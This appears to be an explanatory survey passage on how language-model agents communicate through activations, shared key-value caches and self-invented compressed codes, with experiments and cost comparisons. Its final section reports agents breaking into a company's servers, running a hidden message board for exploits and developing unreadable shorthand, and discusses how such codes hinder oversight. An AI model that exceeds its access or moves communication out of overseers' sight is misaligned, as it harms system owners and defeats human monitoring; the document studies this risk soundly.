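A model writing text must choose one token at a time, even when it is unsure. With CIPHER, an early alternative, the model instead sends an average of the vectors that represent tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives "east" a probability of 0.6 and "north" 0.4 sends 0.6 times the vector for "east" plus 0.4 times the vector for "north". This preserves the uncertainty but saves no computation, because the model still produces one vector for every token it would have written.

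Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, instead pass a single hidden activation from model A to model B:

1. A reads its prompt and stops after layer 26.
2. B reads its own prompt and also stops after layer 26.
3. The program replaces B's vector for the last token of its prompt with A's vector for the last token of its own.
4. B continues through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

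This resembles CommNet's exchange of hidden vectors, except that nobody has trained the models to communicate. Replacing B's vector with A's usually worked better than adding or averaging the two, perhaps because a sum or average is unlike any vector B normally processes. B doesn't lose the question, because it still has its own vectors for the rest of its prompt.

In the first game, A reads that a person is at a landmark and B has to name the country. In the second, A reads news about several companies and B has to choose an investment. The table shows accuracy when A and B are copies of the same model.

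| Communication | Countries, 3B model | Investments, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Investments, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.6% | 2% | 54.3% |
| Text | 69% | 74.3% | 77% | 85.7% |
| Hidden activation | 78% | 90.0% | 83% | 95.7% |
| One model reads both prompts | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

3B and 8B mean three and eight billion weights. A single vector carried most of the information B needed and worked better than a written message.

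The results were less consistent on seven reasoning benchmarks, where the 3B model passed an activation to the 8B model. The method beat a two-round text debate on five, tied on one and lost on grade-school mathematics, where it scored 64 per cent and the debate scored 75. The largest relative gain was 27 per cent, in formal logic, where the score rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about five points.

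The method needs no training if the two models represent information similarly. Otherwise, Ramesh and Li use general text to fit a matrix that translates A's vectors into B's. They fitted one for the 3B and 8B models on 3,072 sentences, and it improved four of the seven scores but lowered the other three. The models don't need the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), but the user needs access to their hidden layers, which rules out models available only through a company's online interface.

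Ramesh and Li calculate that activation passing uses less than a quarter of the computation of text. However, their formulas assume that a model processes its whole prompt again for every token it writes, while ordinary software stores and reuses the earlier results. Suppose two equally large models have a 100-token prompt, a 50-token message and a 10-token answer. Under that assumption, text requires processing 6,500 tokens and activation passing about 1,100. With stored results, the figures are 310 and 210, so activation passing saves only about a third.

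### Sharing cached attention states

In each layer, a language model computes a key and a value for every token. These serve the same purpose as the signatures and values in TarMAC's attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a key–value cache, which can itself serve as a message.

If two agents run the same model, one can continue from the other's cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS that does this. The first agent processes its input, the program passes that agent's keys and values from every layer to the second agent, and the second agent continues as if it had computed them itself. This requires no extra training.

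Different models need a translation. Fu and colleagues train a network called a fuser for each pair while keeping both language models fixed:

1. Both models read the same text and fill their caches.
2. The program pairs their layers, starting from the last, and matches up their tokens.
3. For each layer n, the fuser computes an addition to the receiver's cache Cₙ from both caches: C′ₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, C_sender).
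4. A learned gate decides for each layer whether to include the addition.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the changed cache.

The researchers trained their method on 500,000 examples from a general dataset to lower the receiver's error in predicting the next token of a correct answer. It was about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than text communication and 2.5 times as fast on average. For the two small models in the timing test, it cut the time from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds.

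Later methods reduce the need for training or the size of the translator:

| Method | Training | Must the models match? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation passing | None, or one matrix per pair | Their vectors must correspond, unless a matrix translates them |
| Cache-to-Cache | One fuser per pair | No |
| LatentMAS | None | Yes |
| Latent Cache Flow | A small adapter | No, the adapter translates |
| CacheFuse | None | Their caches must have the same dimensions |

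Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out in *Latent Cache Flow* that Cache-to-Cache translates token by token and so requires both models to have read the same text. Agents usually need to communicate because they have read different things. The Latent Cache Flow adapter sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the models had read different texts, it raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and ran 8.5 times as fast as text communication. When both models had read the same text, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache fuser.

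CacheFuse, from *Think Before You Speak* (2026), blends the caches of models of different sizes without a trained adapter. Its tests covered only models from one family with the same tokeniser.

Caches save time but are very large. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 numbers in each key and each value stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the cache for 100 tokens takes 13 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few hundred bytes. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount of data by sending the cache from only one layer, chosen for its usefulness to the task.

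### Testing whether the receiver uses the cache

A better score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender knew. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether it did in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping caches between examples, which is the same idea as shuffling messages between episodes.

The first step was to set a task that required communication. The sender read four random facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The table shows LatentMAS's accuracy with an 8B model, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

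| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right one | 100% |
| One with irrelevant facts | 24% |
| One from another question | 11% |
| All zeros | 2% |

Receivers given a cache from another question did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This was because they often gave the correct answer to the other question, so they were clearly using the cache's content.

On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, the cache's content made little difference. LatentMAS reports an average gain of 2.8 per cent over text. Cheng and colleagues found that giving the receiver another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points in the main model family, on mathematics, science and medical questions. On the medical questions, setting the cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered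 accuracy by only 0.4, so zeroing alone would have made the cache's content look more important than it was.

The same test with private facts showed no sign that Cache-to-Cache's released fuser passed on the content of a particular example. This fits Rossi and colleagues' point that the method requires both models to read the same text. Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains may be real, but they don't show that one agent can tell another something new.

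Ramesh and Li's country game requires communication, since model B almost never succeeds without a message from model A, but their reasoning benchmarks don't, because both models read the same question. Giving B the activations A computed for a different question would show how much of the gain on those benchmarks comes from what A computed about the question B is answering.

### From English to codes people can't read

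Language models can also change the language they start with. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a platform on which language-model agents repeatedly solve a task together. In the main task, a stranger finds a sick alien called a Veyru and can see its symptoms but doesn't know the treatment. The stranger calls a doctor, who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The alien gets worse if they take too long to communicate.

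The agents in *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) began in English and gradually developed codes that people couldn't understand. One instruction began as a full English sentence and shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them.

New codes developed only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models and could discuss their conventions between rounds. The discussions probably helped because they let the agents explain a new code in a language they already shared. Agents that start from nothing have no shared language for such explanations, so they face the joint exploration problem.

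New agents learned an existing code just from seeing it in use, and weaker models could learn codes they couldn't have invented. Chauhan and Bera's vehicles had no chance to learn an unfamiliar observer's code in this way.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as compositional and say that agents could form new words from meaningful parts. But compositionality doesn't show whether the agents invented a new language or compressed English, because English is compositional too, and replacing each of its words with a character would keep that property. A stronger test would be whether the codes have grammar or distinctions of meaning that a word-by-word translation into English can't reproduce.

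Agents can also develop such codes on purpose. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, language models invent compact notations for reasoning, which need not be readable to people, and keep those that give correct answers with fewer tokens.

### Choosing between the approaches

| | Signals learned from nothing | Text between language models | Activations or caches between language models |
|---|---|---|---|
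| Training for a new task | Often millions of steps | Little or none | Little or none, but some pairs need an adapter |
| Running cost | Very low | High, and rises with message length | High, but often with less delay than text |
| Readability | Usually poor | Good, unless agents develop a code | Poor |
| New partners | Usually need retraining | Can use the same language | Need a compatible model or an adapter |

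LAMARL falls between the first two columns. It uses small networks and readable messages, but its agents need full training and someone has to write the oracle.

Small networks can require less computation than a pretrained language model, even counting their training. Suppose two agents with 100,000 weights each train for 15 million steps and use every step ten times. If an update takes three times as many operations as running the network, training takes about 190 trillion operations, excluding the simulator. A language model with half a billion weights would use as many to write about 2,300 messages of 80 tokens. With 25 training seeds, the break-even point is about 58,000 messages. A team would soon pass that point if it repeated one narrow task all day, but might never reach it if it met a new task or partner every day.

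### Human oversight

Developers can monitor language-model agents by reading their messages, but this becomes harder if the agents stop using ordinary language. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by researchers on the GlossoGen project, warns that unreadable messages would make cheating and collusion harder to detect. It would also be harder to find out why a team made a mistake, or to let a person take over from an agent.

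The post also cites an incident from a cybersecurity evaluation, not a controlled language experiment. OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They set up a hidden message board to share ways of exploiting the servers and developed shorthand to use on it.

A separate study by the start-up Emergence suggests that unreadable messages aren't limited to one task. Emergence's agents, which ran on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models, developed shorthand and gave words new meanings, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people, but Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026) reports that this happened only in some of the simulated worlds.

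In GlossoGen, the pressure to save time is enough to explain why messages became shorter, so an unreadable code doesn't by itself show that agents want to exclude people. When agents communicate in text, investigators can record the messages and compare them with what the agents saw and did, or change a message and observe the response. Similar tests work when agents share hidden activations or caches, but those are unreadable from the start.

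GlossoGen's results suggest that designers could discourage new codes by removing the pressure to be brief or the chance to agree on conventions. That may not be enough once a code exists, since other agents can learn it from use alone.
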